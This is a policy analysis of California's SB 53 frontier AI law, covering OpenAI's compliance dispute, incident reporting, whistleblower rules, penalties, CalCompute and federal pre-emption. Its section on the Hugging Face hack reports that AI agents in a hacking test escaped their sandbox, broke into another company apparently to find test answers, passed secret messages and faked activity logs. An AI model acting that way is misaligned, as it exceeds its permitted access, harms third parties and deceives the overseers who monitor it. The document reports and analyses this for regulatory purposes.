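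OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance." It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of this autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

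The good-faith exception would be of limited use to OpenAI because it protects honest and reasonable statements, and the Act has no equivalent exception to the duty to comply with a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI's admission that the framework was ambiguous helps the company on that point, though it reflects badly on the drafting. OpenAI had set out its reading in the model's safety report. If that reading changed the framework rather than just clarified it, the Act would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

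OpenAI has also written a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance. The website TensorFeed warns that a company with two documents could put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one, which it can weaken whenever it wants, and only the legal minimum in the binding one. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

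### The Hugging Face hack and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models escaped their sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its part.

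At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED attributes this partly to the type of test, writing that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit. The simpler explanation is that nobody was reported killed or injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

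It is harder to rule out that the episode was reportable under the deception provision. According to Mission Local, an investigation published later in August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. If so, the provision would still apply only if the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before the investigation came out, and the reasons OES has given do not address this point. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable," which is true but does not settle whether this incident was.

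Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and those triggered no duty under the Act either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly totals are not due until 2027. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, but told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

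In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The incident rules already apply to unreleased frontier models, so the more important part of the request is to add such conduct as a new kind of incident, which would not depend on deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

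In November, Newsom's administration went further with recommendations that include expanded incident reporting and baseline standards that "the state, not companies themselves," would set (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would no longer write the rules they must follow. The changes need new legislation, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on that legislation after taking office in January.

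## Whistleblowers, penalties and the public computing cluster

Wiener's claim about whistleblowers is true of a fairly small group of employees. His office also writes in the signing statement that the Act creates "a public cloud compute cluster that provides AI infrastructure for startups and researchers." That cluster, CalCompute, does not exist. The Act only orders a plan for one, and only if the Legislature funds it, which it had not done by late 2026.

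### Which employees have protection

The new protection applies to covered employees, whom the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." This clearly includes a researcher on a company's safety team, but probably not an engineer on a product team who happens to notice something alarming.

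The bill gave contractors the same protection until it was amended on 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes meant to address opposition concerns. Many of the people who test models for dangerous abilities work for outside firms, so the Act's protection does not cover them, although they may know as much about a model's risks as the developer's staff do.

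A covered employee may take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk makes its work a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The list does not include journalists, legislators or OES, even though OES receives the companies' own incident reports. The attorney general may, however, pass an employee's report on to other state agencies.

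The Act's whistleblower protections cover risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including those below the computing threshold. A safety researcher can therefore report a danger from a smaller model, even if the company has no duty to publish anything about it.

The Act expressly preserves the rights that employees outside the covered group have under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. That law protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. The Act also makes this protection more useful, because a large frontier developer that ignores its own frontier AI framework now breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it might have broken only a promise.

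Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model can give expert help with a biological weapon, and keeps using it internally with weak safeguards that its framework permits. No one has broken the law, but a member of the safety team can still warn the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates. A product engineer who gave the same warning would have no such protection under the Act, and the general whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking.

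### The advice on reporting dangers

The Working Group had advised the state to consider protecting people who report dangers as well as those who report lawbreaking. Its draft was less clear. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, objected that it seemed to protect warnings about lawful but risky conduct only if the conduct violated company policy. Such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since every new promise would give employees something else to report. They proposed using the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

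The Act uses nearly the same phrase but ties it to catastrophic risk. A covered employee who expects a model to contribute to 20 deaths has no protection under this part of the Act, because the threshold is more than 50. To be protected, the employee would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had also broken the law.

Bullock and Arnold also pointed out that section 1102.5 already covered reports of lawbreaking, so a new AI law covering the same reports would probably be redundant unless it added something. By that standard, the most valuable part of Wiener's whistleblower provisions also has the narrowest scope.

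They also recommended a secure hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for acting on employees' reports. The Act instead lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, which takes calls about all kinds of corporate wrongdoing. This is cheaper, but the person who answers may not understand a report about, for example, a model that disables its own monitoring.

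### How the protection works

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a contract or company policy to prevent one. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example through a notice in the workplace or a written notice every year.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, but must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. (The Act uses the phrase "proscribed by this section" for the employee's activity, where it must mean protected.) The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees a good deal, because the company usually holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone.

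The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to speak, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover reasonable attorney's fees.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in a report.

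An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest suspicion with little evidence may therefore have no protection under the Act if the company identifies them. The Act seems to have kept the Working Group's idea of protecting good-faith reports only where anonymity is the main safeguard.

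The public will learn little about how employees use these whistleblower provisions, because their reports to the state are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals.

### A penalty of up to $1 million

Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in its mid-September 2025 release that under SB 53 "the Attorney General imposes civil penalties for violations of the act." This misstates the procedure. The attorney general has to sue, and a court decides whether the company broke the Act and how much it must pay. Nobody else can sue for the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

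The release also suggests that every violation carries a penalty, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The Act provides no civil penalty if a smaller frontier developer fails to report an incident or misleads the public, so the attorney general would have to look for a remedy in another law. The clause also doesn't cover retaliation, so a whistleblower at a company of any size will normally have to bring the case personally.

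The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies that the clause does cover. It is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, and 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The July version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million. SB 1047's ceiling for a first offence would have started at about $10 million and risen with the cost of training, reaching $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53's ceiling does not depend on the size of the model.

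The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the Act does not define. If a company releases a model without five of the safeguards in its framework, a court might find one violation or five. It might also count each later release separately. Even with a high count, a leading developer could probably pay the total without difficulty.

Businesses, on the other hand, have a reasonable complaint that the clause can punish paperwork errors. A company that publishes a framework missing one of the ten required subjects faces the same maximum penalty as one that ignores its own safeguards, even if the omission made no difference to safety. The good-faith exception covers public statements but not incomplete documents. But a court must fit the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the attorney general can decide not to sue over a trivial one.

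The best defence of the low maximum penalty is that the Act relies mostly on other pressures. A company must keep public commitments that it wrote itself, so a breach is embarrassing and fairly easy to explain. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex drew press coverage, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own framework, before any official took public action. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues also see the Act largely as a way to generate evidence for future policy, which does not require large fines. But publicity works only on breaches that outsiders can see. The penalty matters more when a company is deciding whether to send OES a confidential report about an embarrassing incident.

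Wiener's office also stated accurately in the same release that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." Winshell reports that the bill's liability provisions were dropped during negotiations, after lobbying by the technology industry. People injured by a model gain no new right to sue its developer, but they can still sue under existing law, and the developer cannot escape such a lawsuit just by showing that it complied with SB 53.

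The Act also gives the state no power to stop a release or shut down a dangerous model. In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

### The attorney general and OpenAI

In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack. At the end of September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

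Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

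The lawsuit is not proof that SB 53 works. It alleges public nuisance, a much older kind of claim that governments use against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights or safety. That claim does not depend on the Act's thresholds for deaths or property damage, and a court can order a defendant to stop causing the nuisance. The accusation of deception is closer to the Act, which bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 would add a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

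### CalCompute without money

Wiener and one of the bill's sponsors both described CalCompute as if the Act had created it. On the day Newsom signed the bill, the sponsor welcomed "the creation of a public option for computing power" in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025).

What the Act provides for is a consortium of 14 unpaid members within the state's Government Operations Agency:

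- four representatives of universities, other research institutions and national laboratories
- four experts in technology and AI
- three representatives of labour organisations
- three representatives of the public interest, such as ethicists or consumer advocates

The agency's secretary appoints the first two groups, the Speaker of the Assembly the third, and the Senate Rules Committee the fourth. The agency must send the consortium's plan to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The plan must cover the cost of building and running the cluster, possible sources of funding, who would govern it and how users would be chosen. The Act refers generally to expanding access to computing and does not mention startups as users. The consortium is to try to place the cluster within the University of California.

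The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for them. *What Is CalCompute?*, by the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty who campaign for the cluster, says the project cannot move forward without an appropriation. The coalition's *What the Consortium Does* adds that even the consortium cannot be set up until the money arrives. The coalition's partners include Encode and Secure AI, which helped sponsor SB 53.

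CalCompute did not receive funding in 2026. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's April *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) has one item for carrying out SB 53, which would give the Department of Technology a permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, mainly to review the Act's definitions. It has no item for CalCompute. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), the budget also omitted the project after a review in May.

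The state's other spending suggests that leaving CalCompute unfunded was partly a matter of priorities. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) shows nothing for CalCompute, but it shows $4 million for an education programme at the Government Operations Agency, which the analysts had advised the Legislature to reject, and $5.3 million for stadium lighting at UC Berkeley. A committee of unpaid members would have cost much less than a working cluster, though legislators may have been reluctant to commission a plan for a cluster they did not expect to be able to afford.

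An independent group then formed its own CalCompute Consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the Government Operations Agency "gave us their blessing." The group includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to publish a report by 1 January 2027, the Act's deadline. It is mapping the state's existing computing resources and workforce programmes and finding out who needs more access, which covers some of what the Act calls for. But the Act describes a different consortium, whose members the Legislature's leaders and the agency's secretary would have appointed, and the independent group's report will not commit the state to anything.

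The agency still wants a cluster. In a November report, it recommended a publicly owned CalCompute that would give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced models and look for security flaws. That would provide a way to check companies' claims, which the Working Group wanted and SB 53 mostly lacks. The agency proposes to fund CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations. SB 813 does not require developers to hire these organizations, so for now a surcharge might raise very little and would give companies another reason not to hire them. The surcharge makes more sense alongside the state's November proposal to make independent testing compulsory.

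### Federal law

The Act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, as the US Constitution would require anyway. Since the signing, the Trump administration has continued to oppose state rules that it considers a burden on AI companies. CSIS names two documents that set out this policy: a December 2025 executive order on a national policy framework for AI and the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations.

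Neither document is an act of Congress, so neither overrides SB 53 by itself. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but they need a legal ground that a court will accept. Recommendations have no legal force until Congress acts on them. In November 2026, Newsom called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or, as Newsroom America reports, to use it as "a floor, not a ceiling." A federal law that set only minimum standards could leave the Act in force, but one that barred states from adding their own rules could displace much of it.

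The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. For example, if a military contract barred a company from disclosing anything about a particular model, the company might not have to publish the usual report on it.

To avoid duplicate incident reports, the Act lets OES designate a federal reporting system whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then meet the Act's incident reporting requirements by following the federal rules, and violates the Act if it breaks them. The federal system does not have to send reports to California, however, so the state could remain unaware of incidents at companies that comply this way.

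The September amendments added a clause that overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, although Wiener praised the US Senate for refusing to override state AI rules.
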